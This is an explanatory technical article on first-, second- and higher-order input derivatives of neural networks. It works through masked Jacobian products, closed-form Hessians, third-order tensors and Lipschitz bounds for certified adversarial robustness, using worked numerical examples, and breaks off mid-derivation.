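# Higher-order input sensitivity of neural networks: computing it through the layers and using it to certify robustness

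## Layers, activation masks and the first derivative

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes. For very small changes, the first derivative of the output with respect to the input measures this sensitivity. The second and higher derivatives measure how the first derivative varies between inputs, and so how far from a given input it still gives a usable estimate of the change in output. Researchers use these derivatives to explain single predictions, penalise over-sensitive networks during training, and study robustness, meaning whether the predicted class stays the same when the input changes slightly. Derivatives with respect to the weights, which are used to train the network, are a separate subject.

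In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier assign it to a chosen wrong class. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. They succeeded on every image they tried, usually with changes that a person can barely see. They called the altered images adversarial examples; the change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an example in which adding a little noise to an image of a panda makes a network classify it as a wombat.

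Random noise rarely has this effect, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 200 units to zero on its training images, using perturbations that averaged 0.065 per pixel (root mean square). Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. Testing a network on noisy inputs therefore gives a poor estimate of the worst case. The derivative gives a better one, at least for small changes to the input, because it identifies the direction in which the output changes fastest.

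### The network and its margin

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Layer l takes the list of numbers a_(l−1) from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix W_l and adds a bias vector b_l. The result is the pre-activation:

z_l = W_l a_(l−1) + b_l

The layer then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to each entry separately, which gives the activation a_l = σ(z_l). Each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron. The input is a_0 = x. The last layer, number L, has no activation function, so the outputs are the entries of z_L. In a classifier, these are the scores, one per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Singla and Feizi (2020) use this notation in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* and note that it also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication.

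Robustness depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The margin is positive as long as the correct class scores higher than the rival. Subtracting the rival's row of W_L from the correct class's row gives a network whose only output is the margin, so it is usually enough to study functions that return one number.

Take as a running example a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

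f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2)

Here W_1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W_2 is the single row (1, −0.5), and the biases are zero. At x = (0.5, 0), both pre-activations equal 0.5 and both activations equal tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462, so the output is 0.462 − 0.231 ≈ 0.231. If f is a margin, this positive output means the correct class has the higher score at this point.

### The Jacobian as a masked product

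Suppose the input moves by a tiny amount dx. The first pre-activation moves by W_1 dx. Each unit then multiplies its own share of that movement by the slope of σ at its current pre-activation. Putting these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix gives the activation-derivative mask, D_l = diag(σ'(z_l)), so the first activation moves by D_1 W_1 dx. The next layer multiplies by W_2, then by D_2, and so on up to the output. The matrix of first derivatives, the Jacobian, is therefore an alternating product:

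J(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1

For a single output, J has one row, whose entries form the gradient ∇f. Singla and Feizi build the product one layer at a time. They write B_l for the Jacobian of z_l, start from B_1 = W_1, and apply B_l = W_l D_(l−1) B_(l−1) until they reach the output.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) point out in *RecurJac* that once training has fixed the weight matrices, the Jacobian can vary with the input only through the masks. Analyzing how the gradient changes therefore reduces to analyzing how the masks change.

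A mask entry is a gain whose value depends on the input. An entry of 1 passes a small disturbance at full strength, and an entry of 0 blocks it. In the running example, both entries at (0.5, 0) are 1 − tanh²(0.5) ≈ 0.786. The gradient is the row (1, −0.5), times 0.786, times W_1. Its first component is 0.786 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.393 and its second is 0.786 × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.180, so at this point the output is three times as sensitive to x2 as to x1.

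Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, derives the same product from control engineering and works through a slightly deeper case, with one input and two hidden layers of two units each. At input 0.5, the outputs of the two first-layer units change at rates of 0.740 and −0.238 with respect to the input. One unit in the second layer weights these rates by 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted rates largely cancel, leaving a sum of about 0.156, which the unit's mask entry reduces to 0.073. So a unit can be insensitive because its incoming signals oppose each other or because its own gain is low. Gain is low in saturation, where the activation function is flat, and Moon shows that saturated units are harder for the input to excite.

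The activation function decides what the gains can be:

| Activation function | Mask entry | At z = −2 | At z = 0 | At z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, z) | 0 or 1 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| tanh(z) | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| softplus, log(1 + e^z) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The gain of a ReLU unit jumps between 0 and 1 when its pre-activation crosses zero and is constant otherwise, so between jumps the gradient of a ReLU network is constant and its second derivative is zero. The gain of a tanh unit is highest when the pre-activation is zero and falls toward zero on both sides. Softplus is a smoothed ReLU whose gain rises gradually from 0 to 1.

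Some units can have gains outside the range from 0 to 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) calculate in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the maximum slope is about 1.10 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. By a symmetry in the two functions' formulas, their minimum slopes are about −0.10 and −0.13, so over part of its input range, such a unit's output falls slightly as its input rises.

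### How far the gradient reaches

The Taylor expansion makes the role of each derivative explicit. For a step δ away from x,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀ H(x) δ + …

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the dots stand for terms of third order and higher. Stopping after the gradient term gives a linear prediction. In the running example, a step of 0.1 along x1 from (0.5, 0) has a predicted output of 0.2704 and a true output of 0.2685, an error of 0.0019. For a step of 0.5 the prediction is 0.428, the truth 0.381, and the error 0.047. The step is five times as long and the error about twenty-five times as large, which is what to expect when the neglected second-order term, quadratic in δ, dominates.

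Here the gradient becomes less accurate only gradually, but this is not guaranteed in general. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet moving the input back to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Higher derivatives at x = 2 would not help, because the function is constant around that point and they are all zero too.

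Smooth functions, which have no kinks, have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose slope at x = 1 is about 0.034, although its values at 0 and 1 differ by about 0.993. The linear approximation at x = 1 predicts a value of 0.960 at x = 0. Adding the second-order term lowers the prediction to 0.875, but the true value is 0. The slope at x = 0 is 5, almost 150 times the slope at x = 1, and no finite set of derivatives at x = 1 can rule out such a steep slope unless something else limits how fast the higher derivatives can grow. A bound on the slope over the whole interval between the two points would limit how much the function can change between them.

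### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

Such a limit needs a measure of length. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value, so a limit of 0.1 in ℓ∞ allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at once. For a digit image of 784 pixels, that permits a Euclidean length of up to 2.8, so a robustness claim is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

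The maximum size of the gradient term in the Taylor expansion depends on which norm limits the perturbation. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most ε, the term can reach ε times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient (1.243 in the example). If its ℓ∞ norm is at most ε, the term can reach ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries (1.573), because the worst perturbation changes every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction.

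Matrices also have norms. The operator norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If the lengths of inputs and outputs are both measured in ℓ2, it equals the largest singular value of W and is also called the spectral norm.

A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if |f(u) − f(v)| is at most K times the distance between u and v for every pair of points. Luo and colleagues note that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, the smallest valid K is the largest gradient norm on that domain. For 1 − e^(−5x) with x ≥ 0, this is 5, the slope at x = 0, even though the slope at x = 1 is small. Zhang and colleagues also define a local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold inside a ball around one input.

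*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard network can have a large margin at an input and lose it within a very short distance, so a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Dividing the margin by a known Lipschitz constant of the margin function gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

The masked product gives an easy way to get such a constant. If no mask entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, no mask can lengthen a vector, so the product of the operator norms of all the weight matrices is a valid K. For other activation functions, the product must also include the maximum slope at each layer. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), has a maximum slope of 1/4. Luo and colleagues correct earlier work that had put it at 1, a mistake that loosens the bound by a factor of 4 for every sigmoid layer.

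In the running example the product is √2 × √1.25 ≈ 1.581. This is the true constant, because W_1 stretches all directions equally and both mask entries are 1 at the origin. In most networks the product is larger than the true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the masks in between remove part of the signal. Luo and colleagues report a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman showing that, in wide networks where these directions are random and independent, the product overstates the constant by a factor of roughly π for each hidden layer. Real weight matrices are not independent, so π is only an indication, but Zhang and colleagues also call the product very loose.

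Szegedy and colleagues observed that small layer norms rule out adversarial examples of a given size, but large norms do not prove that any exist. Some networks have no finite global Lipschitz constant. In the attention layers of language models, the weights applied to the input depend partly on the input itself, and Brau and colleagues explain that the Jacobian of such a layer is unbounded.

### Computing, estimating and bounding

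"The sensitivity of the network" can refer to three different quantities, which are often confused. Computing a derivative means evaluating it at one given input. For the gradient, this is routine and involves running the network forward, recording the activation masks and multiplying them with the weight matrices. The result is exact up to rounding but holds only at that input.

An estimate approximates a quantity without a guarantee. For instance, one can estimate the largest gradient norm in a region by sampling points there and keeping the largest value. Zhang and colleagues note that this estimate is usually too low, because the worst point is easy to miss when the input has many dimensions. CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, fits an extreme value distribution to the sampled gradients to estimate the maximum over the whole region. The result may be more accurate, but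 it still has no guarantee.

A bound is a number that provably lies on one side of the true value at every point of a region. Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large network, so practical methods compute an upper bound instead. For example, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) computes strict upper bounds for deep networks and tightens them with information about the region of interest.

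In the running example, the gradient norm at (0.5, 0) is 1.243. Within a distance of 0.1 from that point its maximum is about 1.369, near the lower left edge of the disc, and random samples approach this figure from below. Neither pre-activation can fall below 0.359 inside the disc, so neither mask entry can exceed 0.882, which bounds the gradient norm by 0.882 × 1.581 ≈ 1.394. This bound is slightly above 1.369 because it lets both mask entries peak at once, which doesn't happen at any input in the disc. A safety argument can rely on 1.394 but not on 1.243 or the largest of a million samples, since the gradient norm may be higher elsewhere in the disc. Singla and Feizi make the same distinction for second derivatives. Earlier work penalised an estimate of curvature during training, while they use a bound on it, which lets them certify the result.

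## The second derivative as a sum over hidden units

The gradient varies with the input only through the activation-derivative masks, so the input Hessian depends on how fast each mask entry changes with the input. Singla and Feizi derive a closed form for this Hessian with one term per hidden unit. It holds at any depth if the activation function is twice differentiable.

### Differentiating the masked product

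For a network with one output, the product W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1 is the gradient, written as a row. When the input moves in a direction v, the gradient's rate of change is, by the product rule, a sum with one term per mask. The term for layer l is the same product with D_l replaced by its rate of change.

Entry j of D_l is σ'(z_(l,j)). The pre-activation z_(l,j) changes at the rate (B_l v)_j, where B_l is the Jacobian of z_l with respect to the input, so by the chain rule entry j changes at the rate σ''(z_(l,j)) (B_l v)_j.

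The factors to the right of D_l, from W_l down to W_1, multiply to B_l. The factors to its left multiply to

F_l = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D_(l+1) W_(l+1)

which is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activations a_l. With one output, F_l is a row with one entry per unit: the rate at which the output changes when that unit's activation changes and the rest of its layer stays fixed.

Putting the pieces together and multiplying by a second direction u gives layer l's share of uᵀHv:

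Σ_j F_(l,j) σ''(z_(l,j)) (B_l u)_j (B_l v)_j

This holds for every u and v, so adding up the hidden layers gives the whole matrix:

H(x) = Σ_(l=1)^(L−1) B_lᵀ diag(F_l ⊙ σ''(z_l)) B_l

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The B_l come from the forward recursion that built the Jacobian, B_l = W_l D_(l−1) B_(l−1). The F_l come from a matching backward recursion, which starts at the output with F_(L−1) = W_L:

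F_l = F_(l+1) D_(l+1) W_(l+1)

The backward recursion is backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Singla and Feizi write it in another order, obtaining F for an L-layer network from F for a network one layer shallower. Both orders give the same product, and theirs suits their proof by induction on depth.

The induction starts from the first layer, whose pre-activations are linear in the input and have no second derivative. For any unit with activation a = σ(z), the chain rule gives

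∇²a = σ''(z) ∇z ∇zᵀ + σ'(z) ∇²z

The term with σ'' is the curvature that the unit adds. The term with σ' is curvature from earlier layers, multiplied by the unit's gain. Pre-activations in the next layer are weighted sums of these activations, so their Hessians are the same weighted sums of the activations' Hessians. If the closed form holds for L − 1 layers, one can substitute it for ∇²z. Multiplying by the weights and gains in front of it then turns the F of the shallower network into the F of the deeper one.

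### What each unit contributes

Row j of B_l is the gradient of one unit's pre-activation. Writing it as a column b, the unit's term in the Hessian is

F_(l,j) σ''(z_(l,j)) b bᵀ

The outer product b bᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It describes curvature along b, the direction in input space in which the unit's pre-activation rises fastest, and none at right angles to b. Its coefficient is the second derivative of the unit's activation function, σ'', times the unit's influence on the output. A unit therefore adds nothing to the Hessian if its activation function is locally linear, if its effects on the output cancel in the later layers, or if small input changes don't affect its pre-activation.

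The bends form a second-order mask, diag(σ''(z_l)). Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, list its range for three smooth activation functions:

| Activation function | σ'' at z = −2 | At z = 0 | At z = 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 away from the kink |
| tanh | 0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.77 to 0.77 |
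| sigmoid | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 | about −0.10 to 0.10 |
| softplus | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.25 |

A unit does not necessarily bend most where its gain is highest. A tanh unit has its highest gain at zero, where it does not bend, and it bends most at about ±0.66, where its gain has fallen to two thirds of its maximum. A softplus unit always bends upward, so its contribution has the same sign as its influence on the output.

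In a network with one hidden layer, B_1 is W_1, and the direction of every rank-one term is the same at all inputs. Only the bends vary, so the curvature is comparatively easy to bound. In deeper networks the directions also change with the input, because B_l contains the masks of the layers below.

The Hessian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each hidden unit, so its rank is at most the number of hidden units with a nonzero coefficient. A plain feed-forward network has a stricter limit. Every B_l ends in the factor W_1, so the Hessian has the form W_1ᵀ M W_1 and its rank cannot exceed the width of the first hidden layer, regardless of depth. For example, if a network takes digit images of 784 pixels and has 20 units in its first hidden layer, at most 20 of the Hessian's 784 eigenvalues are nonzero. W_1 maps at least 764 independent input directions to zero, and moving the input along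 them does not change the output.

### The Hessian of the example network

In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2), both pre-activations at (0.5, 0) equal 0.5. Both units therefore have the same bend, σ''(0.5) = −2 × 0.462 × 0.786 ≈ −0.727. Their influences on the output are 1 and −0.5, so their coefficients are −0.727 and 0.363. The rows of W_1 give the directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two rank-one terms are

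- −0.727 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1);
- 0.363 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Their sum has diagonal entries of −0.727 + 0.363 ≈ −0.363 and off-diagonal entries of −0.727 − 0.363 ≈ −1.090. Its eigenvalues are −1.454 and 0.727. In this network the two directions are at right angles, so they are the eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is one unit's coefficient times the squared length of its direction, which is 2. In general the directions are not at right angles, and an eigenvalue combines contributions from many units.

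The output thus curves downward along (1, 1) and half as strongly upward along (1, −1). Along x1, the two effects partly cancel, leaving a second derivative of −0.363. For a step of 0.5 along x1, the linear prediction of 0.428 was too high by 0.047. The second-order term, ½ × 0.25 × (−0.363) ≈ −0.045, lowers the prediction to 0.382, close to the true value of 0.381.

### Contributions from different depths

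The running example has only one hidden layer, so we use a chain of two tanh units with one input, g(x) = tanh(tanh(x)), at x = 0.5 to show how layers combine. The lower unit has a pre-activation of 0.5, a gain of 0.786 and a bend of −0.727. The upper unit has a pre-activation of 0.462, a gain of 0.814 and a bend of −0.703.

The lower unit responds to the input at rate 1 and influences the output through the upper unit's gain of 0.814, so its term is 0.814 × (−0.727) ≈ −0.591. The upper unit responds to the input at rate 0.786 and influences the output at rate 1, so its term is (−0.703) × 0.786² ≈ −0.435. The second derivative is their sum, −1.026. The gain below a unit enters its term twice because B_l appears on both sides of the middle factor, while the gain above it enters only once.

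The terms can also cancel. A bias of −1 on the upper unit moves its pre-activation to −0.538, where tanh bends upward. Its term becomes 0.461, the lower unit's becomes −0.551, and the total is only −0.090. Both units still bend about as strongly as before, so the output can curve only slightly even when the activations curve strongly.

### Convolutions and residual connections

The formula applies unchanged to convolutions, since they are matrix multiplications, with every position in every channel counting as a unit. *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives* (Bakker, Henry and Hodas, 2018) shows that derivatives with respect to the weights, by contrast, have an outer-product form in feed-forward and recurrent layers but not in convolutional ones. Unlike an input pixel, a convolution's weight is shared across many positions, and the derivative with respect to it adds up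 the effects at all of them.

Some networks apply another matrix, U, after the activation function. Wei and colleagues derive the same sum for the Hessian of such layers, except that F_l is replaced by the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output, times U. The middle factor remains diagonal.

In a residual connection, a layer adds its result to its own input: h_l = h_(l−1) + V_l σ(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l). Addition is linear, so the connection creates no curvature, but it does change the recursions. Each step from h_(l−1) to h_l now multiplies derivatives by I + V_l D_l W_l, where the identity matrix I represents the direct path, and the B and F of a unit include contributions from every path through the network. Because the direct path bypasses W_1, the width of the first layer no longer limits the rank, though the number of hidden units and the number of inputs still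 do.

The second derivative that mixes the outputs of two branches depends on how the network merges them. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, trained small image classifiers with two branches that later merge and measured this derivative, leaving out the part due to the curvature of the loss function. When the network added the branch outputs, the norm of the derivative stayed at rounding error, about 10⁻⁸, with either ReLU or SiLU (another name for Swish). When it concatenated them and passed the result through a layer with SiLU, the norm was 0.007 before training and 0.025 after.

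### Layers that mix their units

The middle factor is diagonal because each activation depends on one pre-activation only. Suppose a layer instead computes a = g(z), where each output g_i may depend on every entry of z. The same derivation then gives the layer's contribution as

B_lᵀ M_l B_l, with M_l = Σ_i F_(l,i) ∇²g_i(z_l)

and M_l is in general a full symmetric matrix. One can still split it into rank-one terms through its eigenvectors, but each term then belongs to a combination of units, and the combinations change with the input. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh give a recursion of this kind for any network without loops. The calculus is not new, and in the corrected version of their paper they withdraw their claim to it and credit work going back to Bishop in 1992.

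The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities p that sum to 1, gives the simplest example. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its second derivative with respect to the scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, and the entry linking the first two classes is −0.14. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the input is

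Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_i (p_i − y_i) ∇²z_(L,i)

where J is the Jacobian of the scores and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The part with J on both sides, the Gauss–Newton term, comes from the curvature of the loss. The remaining sum comes from the curvature of the network and contains the hidden-unit terms.

In a ReLU network the scores are locally linear, so only the Gauss–Newton term remains. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derive this case in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. Each row of diag(p) − ppᵀ sums to zero, so with c classes the matrix has rank at most c − 1. Singla and colleagues also prove that the Hessian approaches rank one, with its main direction along the gradient, when there are many classes and the network is very confident.

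For example, if the correct class has probability p_y and the other c − 1 classes share the rest equally, the largest eigenvalue of the middle factor is c × p_y times as large as each of the other nonzero eigenvalues. With 1,000 classes and p_y = 0.99, the ratio is 990. The corresponding eigenvector is proportional to p − y, and Jᵀ(p − y) is the gradient of the loss. Unless J amplifies the other directions far more, the Hessian therefore adds little information about direction beyond what the gradient provides.

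LayerNorm also mixes units. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so each result depends on all the values. Doubling every value leaves the result unchanged (apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant), so the first derivative halves and the second falls to a quarter. LayerNorm therefore adds most curvature where the spread of the values is small. After training, BatchNorm applies a fixed scale and shift, so it adds no curvature.

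Bolshim and Kugaevskikh tested LayerNorm in fully connected networks with six layers of 64 units, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They took second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs of pairs of layers, rather than the network's input, and compared the curvature of the layers with the Gauss–Newton part. The table gives the ratio of the two norms:

| Activation function | No LayerNorm, before training | LayerNorm, before training | LayerNorm, after training |
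|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | below 0.0000001 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| softplus | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| SiLU | 0.23 | 1.97 | 0.36 |
| GELU | 0.36 | 2.30 | 0.52 |

With ReLU, LayerNorm is the only part of the network with a nonzero second derivative, so it accounts for the whole ratio of 0.20 after training. With smooth activations, the experiment cannot separate the activation's contribution from LayerNorm's. The ratio has the Gauss–Newton part in its denominator, so it can fall during training without the layers becoming closer to linear. A ReLU version of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections and BatchNorm, had ratios below 0.00001.

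### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine LayerNorm or a similar normalization with unit-by-unit layers and self-attention. The unit-by-unit layers contribute rank-one terms as before. A self-attention layer updates each token (an item in the input sequence) with a weighted average of value vectors v_j from all tokens. The weights p are a softmax of scores. Each score is the dot product of the token's query vector q with a key vector k_j, divided by a constant τ. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the layer's input.

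If only the query changes, the derivative of the average is V (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Kᵀ / τ, where the columns of V and K are the values and keys. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, derives this expression. The expression is the covariance of values and keys under the attention weights p, divided by τ. Differentiating again gives their third central moment divided by τ². This moment is the weighted average of (v_j − v̄)(k_j − k̄)(k_j − k̄)ᵀ, where v̄ and k̄ are the weighted means.

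For two tokens with keys 1 and −1, values 1 and −1 respectively, and τ = 1, the average for a query q is tanh(q). The covariance is 1 − tanh²(q), and the third central moment is −2 tanh(q)(1 − tanh²(q)). These are the first and second derivatives of tanh, which appear in the earlier formulas as the mask entry and bend of a tanh unit.

In a real layer, the keys also depend on the input. With keys k and −k, the output becomes tanh(qk). At q = 0.5 and k = 1, the second derivatives are −0.727 in q, −0.182 in k, and 0.423 for the mixed entry. A single tanh unit with the same gradient and diagonal entries would have a mixed entry of −0.363. The difference of 0.786 comes from the softmax's first derivative, because the score is a product of query and key, and it raises the rank of this Hessian from one to two. Replacing the softmax with a piecewise linear function would remove the terms that come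 from its second derivative, but not this product term.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh identified the same two sources and measured their combined effect in a model with one attention head and 785 parameters, trained on synthetic data. For the query and key outputs, the curvature of the layers was about 69 times the Gauss–Newton part. In a ReLU network of similar size, the corresponding ratio was zero to within rounding error. This confirms that attention creates curvature of its own. However, the ratio of 69 is a poor measure of how much, because the Gauss–Newton part was very small for that pair and the pairs of layers compared in the two models were not equivalent.

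Softmax attention has some sparsity in its second derivatives with respect to the scores. *Convergent Stochastic Training of Multi-Headed Attention and Understanding LoRA* (2026) notes that softmax acts on each row of scores separately, so all second derivatives across rows are zero. For t tokens, this leaves at most t⁴ nonzero entries out of t⁶. But a Hessian with respect to the tokens can link any pair of them, because each token's key enters every row.

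Recent closed-form Hessians for transformers are mostly taken with respect to the weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the weight Hessian of a full transformer block, and *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the weight Hessian of one attention head through second and third central moments. These results do not give the input Hessian, but it contains the same softmax derivatives. In both Hessians, a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token has central moments close to zero, so its softmax adds little curvature.

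In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) study the input Hessian of the log-probabilities of a transformer, the image classifier ViT-B/16. They report that explicitly computing or penalising this Hessian often makes training about four times slower, so they try to reduce the Hessian indirectly, through the learning rate.

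## Third and higher derivatives as tensors

The input Hessian also changes from point to point, and the third derivative measures how fast. For a network with d inputs and one output, the derivative tensor of order k is the array of all k-th partial derivatives:

T_(i1,…,ik) = ∂^k f / (∂x_i1 ⋯ ∂x_ik)

The first-order derivative tensor is the gradient, and the second-order one is the Hessian. With smooth activation functions, partial derivatives can be taken in any sequence, so the tensor at each order is symmetric, meaning that swapping two indices leaves the entry unchanged.

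The tensor has d^k entries, of which (d + k − 1 choose k) are distinct. For digit images of 784 pixels, the Hessian has 614,656 entries and the third-order tensor has about 482 million. Symmetry reduces the third-order count about sixfold, to 80.6 million distinct entries, but the array is still inconveniently large. At order four, there are about 15.9 billion distinct entries.

Most uses need only contractions, in which the tensor acts on given directions. Contracting the third-order tensor with three directions p, q and r gives a number:

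T[p, q, r] = Σ_(i,j,k) T_ijk p_i q_j r_k

Contracting it with p alone gives a matrix, the rate at which the Hessian changes along p. The third-order term of the Taylor expansion is T[δ, δ, δ] / 6. Hartmann (2026), in *Faà di Bruno is Taylor Composition*, works with derivatives as multilinear maps of this kind and shows that their values on repeated directions determine everything else. At order three, with c(v) = T[v, v, v] / 6,

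T[p, q, r] = c(p+q+r) − c(p+q) − c(p+r) − c(q+r) + c(p) + c(q) + c(r)

A method that only differentiates along straight lines can therefore still recover mixed derivatives, at the price of more lines.

### The layer recursion and Faà di Bruno's formula

For a unit with activation a = σ(z), write z_p for the derivative of z along p, z_pq for its second derivative along p and q, and so on. Differentiating three times gives

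a_pqr = σ'''(z) z_p z_q z_r + σ''(z) (z_pq z_r + z_pr z_q + z_qr z_p) + σ'(z) z_pqr

The σ' term passes on third derivatives from earlier layers, and the σ''' term adds a contribution from the third derivative of the unit's own activation function. The σ'' terms combine the activation's second derivative with second derivatives from earlier layers, so a network can have a nonzero third derivative even where every σ''' is zero. As with the Hessian, the next layer then takes a weighted sum of the units' third derivatives.

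At x = 0.5, the third derivative of g(x) = tanh(tanh(x)), a chain of two tanh units, is 0.396. This is the sum of the upper unit's σ''' term (−0.349), its three σ'' terms (1.205 in total), and its σ' term (−0.460). The σ'' terms, which combine the curvature of both units, are the largest contribution and make the sum positive.

Faà di Bruno's formula extends the recursion to any order. Hartmann derives it from a simple fact about Taylor polynomials: to expand a composition up to order k, substitute the inner function's polynomial into the outer one's and discard all powers above k. Collecting the terms gives

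D^k a[p_1, …, p_k] = Σ_π σ^(|π|)(z) Π_(B in π) D^|B| z[p_B]

The sum runs over all partitions π of the set {1, …, k} into blocks. Each block B contributes one derivative of z, taken along the directions in that block, and the number of blocks |π| is the order of the derivative of σ. *Formal differential variables and an abstract chain rule* (2022) explains that the partitions come from the product rule. A further derivative can act on σ^(|π|), which opens a new block, or on one of the existing derivatives of z, which adds a member to its block.

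| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set partitions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 52 |
| Integer partitions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

When all k directions differ, each unit has one term per set partition of the directions. The number of these partitions is the Bell number. If all the directions are the same, terms with equal block sizes coincide and merge, leaving one term per integer partition, which is a way of writing k as a sum of positive integers. Each merged term is multiplied by the number of set partitions that produced it. These multipliers are 1, 3 and 1 at order three, and 1, 6, 3, 4 and 1 at order four, where they add up to 15, the Bell number for k = 4. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues, 2025) uses this merged form to propagate jets, the lists of Taylor coefficients along a path through input space.

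The gap between the two counts widens quickly, and at order ten there are 115,975 set partitions but only 42 integer partitions. *Spectral Informed Neural Network* (2024) cites the growth of the Bell numbers as a drawback of the formula, but that drawback applies to mixed derivatives, not to derivatives along one line. *A Quasilinear Algorithm for Computing Higher-Order Derivatives of Deep Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2024) uses the one-variable formula in the same forward pass that computes the activations.

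Many mixed derivatives repeat some coordinates and have an intermediate number of terms. Differentiating twice in x1 and once in x2 gives four terms, compared with five for three different directions and three for a single one. In *Computing high-order mixed derivatives in physics-informed neural networks using multi-index Bell polynomials*, Imoto (2026) counts the multiplications for a network with four inputs, which has 330 distinct derivatives through order seven, including the output itself. Enumerating the terms directly takes about 61,000 multiplications per unit, while a recursion that reuses lower-order results takes about 36,000, so the number of terms in the formula overstates the work required.

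### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the pre-activations are linear in the input, and every partition with a block of two or more members contributes zero. Only the term with σ^(k) survives:

T = Σ_j w_j σ^(k)(z_j) b_j ⊗ b_j ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ b_j

Here w_j is the output weight of unit j, b_j is its row of W_1 written as a column, and ⊗ is the outer product, so entry (p, q, r) of a ⊗ c ⊗ d is a_p c_q d_r. Each unit contributes one rank-one term. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) gives this formula at order three.

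In the running example, f(x) = tanh(x1 + x2) − 0.5 tanh(x1 − x2), both units receive input 0.5 at the point (0.5, 0), where σ'''(0.5) ≈ −0.565. Multiplying by the output weights, 1 and −0.5, gives coefficients of about −0.565 for the direction (1, 1) and 0.283 for (1, −1). The four independent entries of the symmetric third-derivative tensor T are then T_111 = T_122 ≈ −0.283 and T_112 = T_222 ≈ −0.848.

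Including the third-order term can improve a prediction or make it worse. For a step of 0.1 along x1, it reduces the error of the second-order prediction from 0.000039 to 0.000008, but for a step of 0.5 it increases the error from 0.0014 to 0.0044. At the larger step, the third-order term is −0.0059 and the fourth-order term is 0.0051. These nearly cancel, so including only the third-order term gives a larger error than leaving out both.

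### Deeper networks

Singla and Feizi write the second derivative as a sum. Differentiating that sum once more gives a compact formula for the third derivative of a network of any depth. Their paper does not include this step, so a numerical test follows it.

With a single index i for all hidden units in all layers, b_i for the gradient of a unit's pre-activation and F_i for its influence on the output, their sum is

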